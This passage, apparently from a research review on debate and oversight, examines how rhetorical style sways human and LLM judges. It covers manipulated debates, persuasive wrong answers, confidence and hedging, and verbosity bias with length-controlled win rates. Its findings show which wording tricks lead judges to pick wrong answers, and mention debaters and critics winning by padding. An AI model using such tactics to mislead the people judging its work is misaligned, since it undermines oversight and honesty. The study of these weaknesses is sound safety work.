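The plain debates do not fit the model well. Judges picked side A in 70.8% of them. That figure should have risen when side A was manipulated, but it was 66.9%. When side B was manipulated, it fell to 49.7%. On their own, these figures suggest that the manipulations helped side B, the second speaker, a great deal and did not help side A. But the 70.8% comes from only 72 people and has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so side A may well have gained something. Comparing the two manipulated groups is more reliable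 because each had nearly 150 judges, and half the difference between them is again 8.6 points.

### What else could explain the shift

Before showing the debates to people, Liu and colleagues screened them by having six language models, ranging from GPT-4.1 Mini to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, judge each one. A manipulated version passed only if at least one model switched to the manipulated side and none switched away from it; otherwise the researchers regenerated it. Some of the versions that passed were very effective on models. With one jargon version of the trophy story, all five models that had correctly picked the culprit's accuser switched to the other side.

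The 8.6 points therefore apply to debates selected for their effect on at least one model. An average speech full of jargon might sway people less. Training debaters to win would also select for wording that works, so choosing debates this way makes the test more relevant to training and less relevant to everyday writing.

Some of the shift may come from changes in content. Verbosity, which has the largest estimate of the four, also adds a reason to the argument. Anchoring changes the argument's structure by adding a sentence that directs attention to one interpretation. Fallacies keep the facts but replace the reasoning, so a judge who accepts one has made a logical error, whatever the tone. Only jargon changes just the wording, so the study's evidence on whether style by itself sways people is the jargon estimate of 7.2 points, with an interval that includes zero.

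The manipulations may have been more effective because the opponent did not respond to them. The researchers reused the opponent's speeches from the plain debate, so the opponent never objected to a fallacy or explained the jargon, and its rebuttal answered the planned accusation however the accuser worded it. Liu and colleagues write that presentation can influence judgments even when an opposing side has the opportunity to respond. But the opponent in their debates could respond only to the accusation, not to its presentation, so the experiment does not test the main protection that debate is supposed to offer.

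The study did not vary how confident the speakers sounded. The model had instructions not to change how certain the speaker was, and an automated quality check scored each side on six criteria, including whether its delivery was "clear, fluent, confident". Each side needed at least 27 of 30 points in total. Judges therefore compared two polished, confident speakers in every debate, so the study cannot show what happens when one side sounds surer than the other.

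### Speaking order and the judges' own confidence

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The gap was wider in the plain debates, where they were right 75% and 32% of the time. The manipulated side also won more often when it spoke first (67%) than when it spoke second (50%). Liu and colleagues conclude that the first speaker has an advantage, which would be larger than the effect of any of their manipulations.

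But speaking order never varied within a story. The culprit's accuser always spoke first in the quarterback and necklace debates and second in the briefcase and trophy debates. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the first pair and 29% and 51% in the second. This pattern could come from an advantage for the first speaker, or the quarterback and necklace debates may have happened to make the culprit easier to spot.

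Votes from the mystery website give some support to the order explanation, because neither pair of stories looks obviously harder. Readers there saw the whole story, and in each pair they clearly preferred the culprit to the rival in one story, while the margin was much smaller in the other. But the judges saw debates instead of stories, and a case that is clear in the original may be unclear in the debaters' summaries. Running each debate in both orders would separate the effect of order from that of story difficulty. The 8.6-point shift does not have this problem, because every story contributed some debates in which the first speaker was manipulated and some in which the second was.

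Judges also rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The 107 who chose 6 or 7 were right less than half the time. Judges overall were right only 51.5% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the most confident did worse than the rest, but their confidence was clearly no sign of being right. In the manipulated debates, each extra point of confidence was associated with 19% higher odds of having picked the manipulated side, though this association only just reached significance (p = 0.048).

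Paying attention to evidence did not seem to help judges resist manipulation. Of the 196 judges who explained their verdict in a manipulated debate, 62% had picked the manipulated side. Among the 45 of them who cited physical evidence, such as heel marks in a carpet, 69% had. The manipulations mostly altered how the debaters presented evidence, so a judge could focus on the evidence and still be influenced. Judges who could say afterwards which side was manipulated did pick it less often.

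### A persuasive wrong answer against a plain right one

A confident tone was part of an earlier experiment in which language models served as both advocates and judges. *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025) used TruthfulQA, a set of questions on which many people hold false beliefs. One advocate received the correct answer and explained it neutrally, while the other received a known wrong answer and defended it. Each spoke once, without rebuttal, and then the judge chose. When the question was whether sharks can get cancer (they can), for example, the persuasive advocate insisted "Absolutely not" and claimed that sharks have a unique immune system.

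Agarwal and Khanna tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Granite, Phi and Qwen families. The same model played all three roles. They varied the word limit from 30 to 300 in steps of 30, with the same limit for both advocates, and put the two answers in random order.

The persuasion override rate is the share of questions on which the judge picks the wrong answer. Agarwal and Khanna wanted a measure that counts a confident mistake more heavily than a hesitant one, so they weighted each verdict by the judge's confidence:

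CW-POR = Σ oᵢcᵢ / Σ cᵢ

Here oᵢ is 1 if the judge picks the wrong answer to question i and 0 if it picks the right one, and cᵢ is the judge's confidence. CW-POR stands for confidence-weighted persuasion override rate. The confidence is the product of two numbers. The first is the judge's own rating from 1 to 5, divided by 5. The second is the larger of the probabilities the model assigns to the two possible verdicts, after they are rescaled to add up to 1. A judge that rates its confidence at 4 and assigns a rescaled probability of 0.92 to its preferred verdict has a confidence of 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736.

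Suppose a judge is wrong on 3 of 10 questions, so its override rate is 30%. If its confidence is 0.8 when wrong and 0.5 when right, the weighted rate is 2.4 / 5.9, or 41%. If its confidence is 0.4 when wrong and 0.8 when right, the weighted rate is 1.2 / 6.8, or 18%. The weighted rate exceeds the ordinary one only when the judge is on average more confident in its mistakes than in its correct verdicts. Comparing the two rates therefore reveals something about the judge's calibration that neither rate shows alone.

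Agarwal and Khanna charted the override rates without listing the numbers, and described the pattern in the text. For most of the models, the weighted rate was lowest when advocates had 90 to 120 words. With longer speeches, it rose again for Mistral but stayed fairly low for Phi-4, the steadiest of the five. Most models, though not Mistral or Qwen, also did worse on the ordinary questions in TruthfulQA than on those written to trick a model. The probabilities that judges assigned to their verdicts were usually higher when the verdicts were right. The judges' stated confidence was less reliable, and Phi-4 still reported high confidence when it was wrong.

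The persuasive prompt asked for a forceful, emotionally charged argument, ruled out any sign of doubt, and told the advocate to leave out opposing evidence. The neutral advocate had to be concise and objective. A judge that sided with the persuasive advocate might have responded to certainty, emotion or a one-sided selection of facts. It might also have accepted an invented reason, such as the sharks' immune system, which is content and not style.

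The persuasive advocate was also always wrong, so the design omits the half of the balanced test in which the persuasive advocate is right. It has no condition in which both advocates are neutral, either. A small model may already favor a common misconception before it reads any argument, and would then pick the wrong answer even if the advocate argued neutrally. If the override rate were 35% against a persuasive advocate, for example, style would account for only 2 percentage points if a neutral advocate defending the same falsehood would have won 33% of the time, but 20 points if the neutral advocate would have won 15%.

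### Rhetoric without a better case

Mathematics makes it easier to separate style from substance, because persuasive language cannot make a wrong solution correct. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tested 14 models that scored solutions to problems from six mathematical benchmarks. All 14 were susceptible to persuasive language and frequently gave inflated scores to incorrect solutions. If the same language raised the scores of correct solutions by as much, a comparison between a correct and an incorrect solution would still come out right when both were equally persuasive, and the harm would come when only the incorrect one was persuasive.

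In law, a skilled advocate may win with better wording or by thinking of arguments the judge had missed. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tries to distinguish the two by giving both opposing advocate models the arguments from the original case. An advocate that wins by finding better arguments should then lose some of its advantage. In 14 of 20 combinations of models, advocates swayed the judge less when they had those arguments, which suggests that content accounts for some of the persuasion. The evidence is modest, because at least 14 of the 20 would come out this way about 6% of the time if the arguments made no difference and the combinations were independent.

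The clearest evidence against a large role for rhetoric comes from judges that assess answers about images. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) compared 41 persuasion techniques across 14 judge models. Three other models rated how much persuasive rhetoric each explanation contained beyond its description of the evidence. Across the techniques, these ratings had a rank correlation of 0.00 with the drop in the judges' success on wrong answers. Judges reacted differently to the same technique, so an average over all 14 could hide effects on some of them. Still, persuasive explanations as a group made 11 of the 14 judges do worse even on questions they could answer. The judges seem to have been influenced more by whether a wrong answer had a plausible explanation than by how forcefully it was put.

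## Confident wording

People choosing between advisers often treat certainty as a sign of knowledge, a habit psychologists call the confidence heuristic. *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) tested it in three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers, who each estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. One adviser's probabilities roughly matched how often he was right, and the other's were too extreme. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. They also thought he knew more and, in the third experiment, that he had picked the right direction more often.

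According to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), an early press release about the research, two financial advisers judged 24 stocks and got the same number right. Two-thirds of the students in the study said they would rather hire the overconfident one.

Someone who hires the more confident of two advisers may be hiring the worse forecaster. Suppose both advisers are right about 17 of 24 stocks, but one always claims 70% confidence and the other always claims 95%. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, would be 0.207 and 0.265. The second adviser would do worse than someone who answered 50% every time, which scores 0.25. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) note that advisers may overstate their confidence on purpose because they believe it benefits them.

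Treating confidence as a sign that someone is right makes sense when people are more likely to sound confident if they are right than if they are wrong, as is often the case between people who want the same outcome. beSpacific, a research blog, reposted the abstract of three experiments on this heuristic, using pairs of people in which one member had strong information about a target. The heuristic appeared with faces and, more strongly, with geometric shapes. It was about as strong when the pairs communicated by computer as when they met face to face. This suggests that it depends more on words, which are all a judge sees when reading an AI system's argument, than on voice or posture.

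### When the speaker turns out to be wrong

Confidence can also backfire, as Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues showed with courtroom witnesses in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007). Jarrett (2007) describes their two experiments in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In the first, 48 students each read one of four versions of a transcript about a campus theft. The key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted some uncertainty, and in half of the versions got a time wrong by an hour and a half. Readers found the sure witness more credible when there was no error, but the uncertain witness more credible when there was one. They were as likely to reach a guilty verdict when an uncertain witness had made the error as when a sure witness had not.

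The second experiment was closer to a debate. Its 103 participants read conflicting accounts of a car accident from a confident witness and an uncertain one, and at first believed the confident witness more. They then learned that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day. Although these mistakes had nothing to do with the accident, participants now found the uncertain witness more credible.

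By Bayes' rule, a confident error should lower a juror's trust in a witness more than a hesitant error. Suppose one witness makes every claim with 95% confidence and another makes every claim with 60% confidence. The juror thinks each witness has an 80% chance of being calibrated and a 20% chance of being right only half the time, whatever confidence they state. The juror should give the confident witness's first claim an 86% chance of being true, and the hesitant witness's a 58% chance. If both claims are wrong, the juror should start to doubt the confident witness's calibration, because a calibrated witness who claims 95% confidence is wrong only one time in twenty. The chance that the confident witness's next claim is true falls to 63%, while the hesitant witness's stays at 58%. After a second mistake by each, the figures are 52% and 57%, so the juror should trust the hesitant witness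 more. A juror who began with a 50% chance that each witness was calibrated should trust the two about equally after one mistake each.

MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney ran two more experiments with opposing accident witnesses. They conclude that people assume confidence is a valid cue until they have evidence about how well a speaker's confidence matches the facts, and then judge the speaker by that match.

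Whether listeners get that evidence turns out to matter a great deal. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, asked people to guess strangers' weights from photographs of their head and shoulders. Each participant made a first guess, received an estimate from an adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body, and could then revise. Confident advisers claimed to be 95% sure on average, and unconfident ones 30%. Independently of this, an adviser was either right about all of the first five photographs or wrong about all of them. Sah and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the advice:

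persuasion = |final guess − first guess| / |advice − first guess|

A score of 1 means that the participant adopted the adviser's estimate, and 0 means that they ignored it.

In the first study, 184 participants learned the true weight after each of the first five photographs. Accurate advisers scored 0.84 for persuasion and inaccurate ones 0.54, and confidence made no significant difference to persuasion. It did affect credibility ratings, raising those of accurate advisers from 3.67 to 4.00 and lowering those of inaccurate advisers from 2.84 to 2.23.

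The second study, with 377 participants, varied whether people could find out how accurate the adviser had been. Some got this feedback free, some got none, and some could buy it before each photograph for one lottery ticket, half of what a perfect answer earned.

| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Persuasion, confident adviser | Persuasion, unconfident adviser | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
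| None | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.003 |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.011 |

Without feedback, people almost completely adopted a confident adviser's estimates, whether the adviser was accurate (0.77) or inaccurate (0.79). They also rated both kinds of adviser as equally accurate.

Confidence also discouraged people from checking the advice. When feedback was for sale, 53% of those with an unconfident adviser bought it at least once, against 35% of those with a confident one. Among people who never bought any, confident advisers scored 0.83 and unconfident ones 0.42. Among buyers, the scores were 0.67 and 0.68. Buyers chose to buy, so they may have been more sceptical to begin with, but the comparison of how many people bought feedback rests on random assignment. When a confident adviser is wrong, people are therefore more likely to believe the advice and less likely to look for the error.

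Information about accuracy is not always enough, because people must also find it easy to use. Price and Stone's students had some information about the advisers' accuracy but still preferred the overconfident one. Sah and colleagues suspect that the students found it harder to compare confidence with accuracy than Tenney's readers did.

Some listeners discount confidence even when they haven't learned of any error. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that reflective thinkers regard moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation allows high certainty. Price and Stone's third experiment instead suggested that people who enjoy thinking more strongly prefer the overconfident adviser. *Expert witness confidence and juror personality* (2009) found that moderately confident expert witnesses were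 the most credible. *Judging guilt and accuracy* (Dodson and Dobolyi, 2017) reports that people discount highly confident eyewitnesses who justify an identification by citing a particular feature. In each case the listener has some idea of how much certainty the situation allows, or of what a good reason sounds like.

A judge in a consultancy usually doesn't learn whether the consultant was right until after the verdict, if at all, and may be unable to tell how much certainty is reasonable on the subject. The judge is then in much the same position as Sah's participants without feedback. In a debate, the opponent can expose a confident mistake, but this only helps if the judge believes the opponent. Tenney's participants, by contrast, learned of the witnesses' mistakes from the experimenters, who had no side in the case.

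### Assertive answers from AI systems

Confidence had a similar effect on people who rated AI text, even though they could look up the facts. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five language models summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. Some instructions asked for an authoritative, persuasive answer and others for a cautious, uncertain one. Paid raters, who did not see these instructions, marked whether each response contained factual errors, and the researchers checked a subset themselves. The table gives the percentage of responses in which the raters and the researchers each found a factual error, excluding responses that refused the request.

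| Style of response | Raters found an error | Researchers found an error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| No style requested | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive responses, where the raters found the fewest. The researchers found errors in about 11 times as many assertive responses as the raters did, but in less than twice as many cautious ones. The raters treated an assertive tone as a sign of accuracy, although in this sample it was, if anything, associated with more errors.

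The percentages are imprecise because the researchers checked only 300 responses for each type of error, or about 60 in each style. The difference between 12.5% and 24.6% is therefore a difference between about 6 responses and 14. The researchers also knew what they expected to find, and acknowledge that their own ratings are not strictly unbiased. The instructions also changed more than tone. Cautious responses tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, which may explain why they contained fewer errors, but doesn't explain why raters missed so many more of the errors in assertive responses.

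Raters were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 for each pair of responses and typically more than £13 an hour, so most of them probably spent less than three minutes checking each pair for seven kinds of error. Spending longer on checking would have lowered their hourly pay, much as Sah's participants had to buy feedback if they wanted it.

Raters' general impressions probably also affected their ratings. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters a response to a different request. The raters marked these responses as less factual, even though an irrelevant answer can be true. Similarly, someone who likes an assertive answer may find fewer errors in it. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality ratings at 0.68, though this could also be because better answers sound more assertive.

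### Hedges and LLM judges

LLM judges are also sensitive to confidence, but they do not simply prefer the surest wording. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024) studied epistemic markers, the words and phrases that express how sure a speaker is. They took the 20 expressions of certainty and the 20 expressions of doubt that language models use most, and had GPT-4o add them to existing answers without changing what the answers claimed. People then edited the results to sound natural.

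In one test, a judge saw a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and decided whether the model's answer was correct. When GPT-4o judged correct answers written by GPT-4, it accepted 92.7% of the plain versions, 91.2% of those with an expression of certainty, and only 73.7% of those with an expression of doubt, such as "I'm not sure". Llama 3 8B, the smallest judge, accepted 95.0% of the plain versions but only 47.8% of the doubtful ones. Both judges rejected many correct answers because of the added doubt, even though they had the reference answer.

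Hedging also made GPT-4o accept fewer wrong answers (11.4%, down from 17.9%), so it was stricter with hedged answers whether or not they were right. GPT-4o may have treated some hedged answers as failures to answer. One example in the test set begins with a disclaimer that it cannot give a definitive answer, and then gives one. Of the five judges, only GPT-4 Turbo accepted slightly more of GPT-4's correct answers when they were hedged (88.5% against 86.5%).

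The other test gave judges a correct and an incorrect response to the same instruction, in both orders, and asked which was correct. Lee and colleagues tested all nine combinations of plain, certain and doubtful wording, so their published accuracies show how strongly each style pulls judges away from another. The table gives these pulls in percentage points, again as half the gap in accuracy between opposite pairings:

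| Judge | Certain over doubtful | Plain over doubtful | Plain over certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6 | 23.7 | 8.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12.5 | 16.2 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 8.9 | 11.8 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o | 2.3 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.2 | 4.3 | 2.1 |

All five judges preferred certain wording to doubtful wording, and plain wording to both. An advocate before these judges would do best to state its claims flatly, without admitting doubt or insisting on certainty. These preferences were much weaker in the more capable judges. But GPT-4o, which wording barely affected when it compared two responses, was the judge that rejected so many hedged answers when it saw them one at a time, so a small effect in one task doesn't imply a small effect in another.

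Even a moderate preference for confident wording can reverse a judge's ranking when the competing answers are closer in quality. Lee and colleagues had Llama 3 70B compare responses from GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, where both, one or neither might be correct. It preferred GPT-4o's responses 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% after the researchers added expressions of doubt to them. A judge could therefore choose a weaker adviser over an honest one because the honest one admits uncertainty.

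### Are people less biased than models?

*Faithful or Fabricated* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) summarises these results as showing that language models penalise expressions of uncertainty and humans do not. The evidence on humans is thin, as it comes from nine people, three for each style of wording, who each rated 100 answers. They were right on 87.3% of plainly worded answers, 87.3% of confidently worded ones and 87.0% of doubtfully worded ones. With 300 ratings per style, each figure has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so a small bias could have gone unnoticed.

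The contrast with models is also less sharp than the summary implies. When accuracy is calculated in the same way, over right and wrong answers together, hedging lowered it by about 26 points for Llama 3 8B and 10 for GPT-4o, but by only about 1 point for Llama 3 70B. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy was almost unchanged. The human result is compatible with the results for Llama 3 70B and GPT-4 Turbo.

More importantly for oversight, the nine people had the reference answer. They could ignore the wording because they only had to compare each answer with the reference. Sah's participants without feedback and Hosking's raters had no answer key, and confidence influenced both groups. The result from Lee and colleagues therefore provides little evidence about a human judge who has to decide whether an unfamiliar claim is true.

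Tapwal and colleagues also tested confident wording. They had a language model write two paraphrased summaries of the same document, rewrote one in a more assertive tone without changing its facts, and asked which was better. When five open models gave a direct verdict, the share of verdicts for the assertive summary rose by 4 to 11 percentage points. In about half to two-thirds of cases, the judge's explanation also echoed the confident tone. Lee's judges, by contrast, preferred plain wording to wording with an added expression of certainty. Both results can hold if judges like an assertive tone but dislike phrases such as "very confidently" in the middle of an answer.

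This newer experiment provides little evidence about current frontier judges. All five models date from 2023 and 2024 and have between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and Lee's judges of similar size were far more sensitive to wording than the larger ones. The results also have no confidence intervals.

### Does a debater's confidence track its reasoning?

A debater's confidence could help a judge if it rose and fell with the quality of the argument. In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) looked for this link using the debaters' token probabilities. A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to each token it might write next. The logarithms of these probabilities give a measure of the model's confidence in its wording. In each debate, an agent called the Constructor built an answer and another called the Auditor checked it. An LLM judge scored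 each agent's reasoning on how well it followed instructions, justified its claims and used evidence. The judge also flagged critical failures.

The link between confidence and the judge's scores was about twice as strong for the Constructor as for the Auditor. Keramati and colleagues also tested whether low confidence could reveal critical failures. They used AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen flawed piece of reasoning has lower confidence than a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. AUROC was 0.804 for the Constructor and 0.634 for the Auditor.

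If this holds more widely, a critic's confidence is a poor guide to whether its criticism is sound. That would be a problem for debate, which relies on criticism to expose wrong answers. But the results come from one kind of task, scoring work against a rubric, and an LLM judge rated the quality of the reasoning. A judge who reads a debate also doesn't see token probabilities. A model can write "certainly" when its probabilities are spread over many alternatives, or "perhaps" when they are not, so a link between probabilities and reasoning doesn't show that confident wording is informative.

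None of the debate experiments described here isolates the effect of a confident tone. Liu and colleagues held certainty constant, and Agarwal and Khanna varied it along with other things. A balanced test of tone would also need an opponent who can respond, because Tenney's experiments suggest that confidence can hurt a speaker once a single mistake is exposed.

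## Length

Verbosity bias is a preference for longer text beyond what its content merits. Researchers can make an argument sound more confident without changing what it claims, but making it longer usually changes its content too. The extra words may add evidence or only repeat the case, so anyone measuring the bias must first decide how much they are worth. In Liu and colleagues' detective-story debates, for example, the wordier side also had an extra reason in its favour.

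Hu, Song and colleagues, in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, split an answer's win rate into two components. Desirability covers qualities that do not depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which depends on length. In their experiments, length influenced LLM judges through information mass, so some preference for longer answers is reasonable when a reader wants a thorough one. That preference is less reasonable in a debate, where the judge has to find the right answer and a wrong answer can also contain plenty of information.

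### Padding an answer and cutting it short

Two tests help separate length from content. In the padding test, the researcher adds redundant text to an answer and asks the judge to compare the two versions. An unbiased judge should rate them equal or slightly prefer the shorter one. In the truncation test, the researcher cuts a complete answer short, and an unbiased judge should prefer the complete version.

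Neither test is enough alone, because a judge who always picks the longer text would pass the truncation test, and one who always picks the shorter text could look sensible in the padding test.

| How the judge decides | Padded pair | Truncated pair |
|---|---|---|
| By length alone | Longer version | Complete version |
| By content | Tie, or shorter version | Complete version |
| By brevity alone | Shorter version | Truncated version |
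| At random | No consistent preference | No consistent preference |

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave both tests to five LLM judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. The paper came out in April 2026, but Soumik ran the tests between April and June 2025, so the results are for models that are now more than a year old.

For the padding test, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 50 questions on mathematics, coding, facts, creative writing and following instructions. It then elaborated on each answer without adding new facts, which raised the average length from 64 words to 178. For the truncation test, Soumik took 25 thorough answers averaging 485 words and cut each at a sentence boundary, leaving an average of 182 words. The judges could choose either version or declare a tie.

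The score for padded pairs is

b = P(judge prefers the longer version) − P(judge prefers the shorter version)

A judge's length score is the share of pairs in which it picks the longer version minus the share in which it picks the shorter. The score runs from −1, if the judge always picks the shorter version, to +1, if it always picks the longer. A judge that picks the longer version in 30 of 50 pairs, picks the shorter in 10 and calls 10 ties scores 0.60 − 0.20 = +0.40. A score of zero can mean that the judge called every pair a tie or that it picked the longer and shorter versions equally often.

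| Judge | Padded pairs: score b | Truncated pairs: complete version preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

Llama and the two Gemini models preferred padded answers, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude leaned towards the shorter version. All five usually recognised the complete answer when the other version had lost content. (One line in the paper still claims that every model preferred shorter answers, which these corrected figures contradict.)

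With only 50 pairs, each score has a margin of error of up to about 0.28. The preferences of Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are too large to be chance, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's is borderline. Claude's score of −0.12 means it chose the shorter version only six more times than the longer one, which is weak evidence that it prefers brevity. But the gap of more than 0.5 between Claude and either Llama or Gemini 2.5 Pro is hard to attribute to chance. Verbosity bias therefore varies by judge, and a correction that suits one judge could be wrong for another.

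Length bias also varies with the prompt, and more elaborate prompts shifted both judges toward longer answers. When Soumik asked for step-by-step analysis before the verdict, GPT-4o's score rose from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.06. A prompt that combined this analysis with ratings for qualities such as completeness and depth, and showed each pair in both orders, produced scores of +0.28 for GPT-4o and +0.14 for Claude. Soumik suggests that the elaborate prompts may lead judges to see the longer answer as more thorough.

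In 16 of the 50 pairs, the version that Gemini was supposed to expand came out shorter than the original. Soumik scored these pairs by actual length, so the longer version is the original answer, which may contain no padding. A fifth of the questions also asked for creative writing, where a fuller version may be better. The truncation test is easy because an answer that stops after 40% of its length has an obvious gap, whereas a consultant who leaves out one damaging passage gives the judge no such sign.

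In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had a model pad the worse of two responses, so that a judge drawn to length would choose wrongly. Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, scored 73.9% when it answered immediately and 83.5% when it reasoned first. But reasoning also improved its accuracy without any padding, from 60.1% to 78.8% on RewardBench's difficult chat questions, the benchmark's hardest comparisons for this model. The higher score on padded responses may therefore come from better judgement in general rather than less attraction to length.

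### Longer explanations and human confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested whether longer explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. In the experiment that varied length, 179 people each saw a language model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The questions were either trivia or multiple-choice questions from academic subjects.

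Each answer came with a long, short or minimal explanation. The long version had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short version 24 or 34. The minimal version, about nine words, gave no reasons, only the answer and how sure the model claimed to be, as in "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." The researchers also varied this stated confidence. Every question appeared about equally often in each style, so an explanation's length did not indicate whether the answer was right.

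Steyvers and colleagues found that people were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. The data were 25 times more likely if long and short explanations had different effects on confidence than if they had the same effect (a Bayes factor of 25). The Bayes factor for a difference between short explanations and none was over 100.

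The extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC of their confidence ratings, which measures this ability and is 0.5 at chance, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation. The data were about four times more likely if these two conditions did not differ than if they did. Longer explanations raised people's confidence in right and wrong answers alike, which made them more willing to accept either.

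The models had useful information that their explanations did not convey. In a separate experiment with ordinary explanations, the probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers scored 0.75 to 0.78 at separating right answers from wrong ones, while people reading the explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60. People's own knowledge did not make up the difference. On the multiple-choice questions, across all styles of explanation, their final answers matched the model's 82% of the time and were no more accurate. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

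Steyvers and colleagues infer that people read the explanations superficially and used length as a cue. But their long explanations could contain more reasoning, since they were not padded copies of the short ones. Going from nine words to a short explanation also adds reasons where there were none, so comparing the short and long explanations is the better test of length.

*Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), a randomised trial, came closer to isolating the effect of padding. Researchers made a longer version of each of ten reviews of scientific papers without changing the underlying content. Evaluators then rated the quality of one version or the other. According to Steyvers and colleagues, readers found the longer reviews more persuasive and informative.

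### Limiting the number of words

The simplest correction is to stop one side from writing much more than the other. Khan and colleagues needed such a limit when they tried to improve debaters. In one method, a model criticised a draft speech and the debater revised it. The revised speeches won more often, but they were often much longer, so the researchers could not tell whether the arguments had improved.

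In a small tournament, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 argued with targets of 100, 200 or 300 words per speech. Debaters with higher targets won more often before a GPT-4-Turbo judge. Longer speeches have room for more quotations, so the extra wins may be due to evidence, padding or both. But the result does show that comparing debaters can be misleading if they write different amounts.

In the main experiments, the researchers limited debaters to 150 words per turn and consultants to 300, which capped a three-round transcript at 900 words under both protocols. Models often miss a word target, and Claude sometimes overshot by 70 words, so the researchers asked debaters for 100 words and rejected any speech shorter than 70 words or longer than 150. One debater could still write about twice as much as the other within those limits.

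A word limit also has a drawback, because an error may take more words to explain than to make. Suppose each debater has three turns of 150 words, and one debater uses a turn to make five false claims of 30 words each. If the opponent needs 60 words to quote the relevant passage and explain each mistake, answering all five takes 300 words, which leaves only one turn for the opponent's own case. If the opponent answers only two, the judge may take silence on the other three as agreement.

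Some of the wrong verdicts in Khan and colleagues' debates fit this concern. In 14% of all the wrong verdicts, the right answer was only implicit in the story, so the judge would have had to accept a large inference. In 26%, the debater with the right answer did not respond adequately to the opponent. More space might have helped in these cases, but the researchers did not record whether the debater had run out of words. Their tournament also does not show which limit is best, because it measured who won at each length, not how often the judge was right.

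Length limits are still useful in training despite this drawback, because critics have learned to win by writing more. A debater under a limit can still pad its argument, but that leaves fewer words for evidence.

### Correcting the win rate for length

Another approach leaves the answers unchanged and estimates how the judge would have decided if they had been equally long. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) applied it to AlpacaEval, an automated ranking of chatbots. Each chatbot answers 805 instructions, and a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares its answers with those of a fixed baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. The chatbot's win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers its answer.

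The uncorrected win rate was easy to manipulate. The baseline model scores 50% against itself by definition, but asking it to be concise lowered its win rate to 22.9%, and asking for as much detail as possible raised it to 64.3%.

To remove the effect of length, Dubois and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the judge's preferences. With the baseline fixed, it can be written as

log[p / (1 − p)] = θ + φ tanh(d / s) + ψγ

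Here p is the probability that the judge prefers the chatbot's answer to a given instruction. The other symbols are:

- θ is the chatbot's general advantage over the baseline.
- d is the length of the chatbot's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference across instructions.
- φ is the strength of the length effect. The tanh function levels off, so each further increase in length counts for less.
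- γ is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and ψ is how much that difficulty affects the comparison with this chatbot.

The length-controlled win rate comes from setting d to zero, which removes the middle term, and averaging the resulting probabilities over all the instructions.

In an invented example that ignores the difficulty term, a chatbot's answers are as long as the baseline's on half of the instructions and 200 words longer on the other half. The length difference d has a standard deviation s of 100 words, so d / s is 2 for the longer answers, and tanh(2) is 0.964. The regression in this example gives θ = −0.2 and φ = 0.8.

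| Answers | Log-odds of winning | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Same length as the baseline's | −0.2 | 45.0% |
| 200 words longer | −0.2 + 0.8 × 0.964 = 0.571 | 63.9% |
| All, uncorrected | – | 54.5% |
| All, length-controlled | −0.2 | 45.0% |

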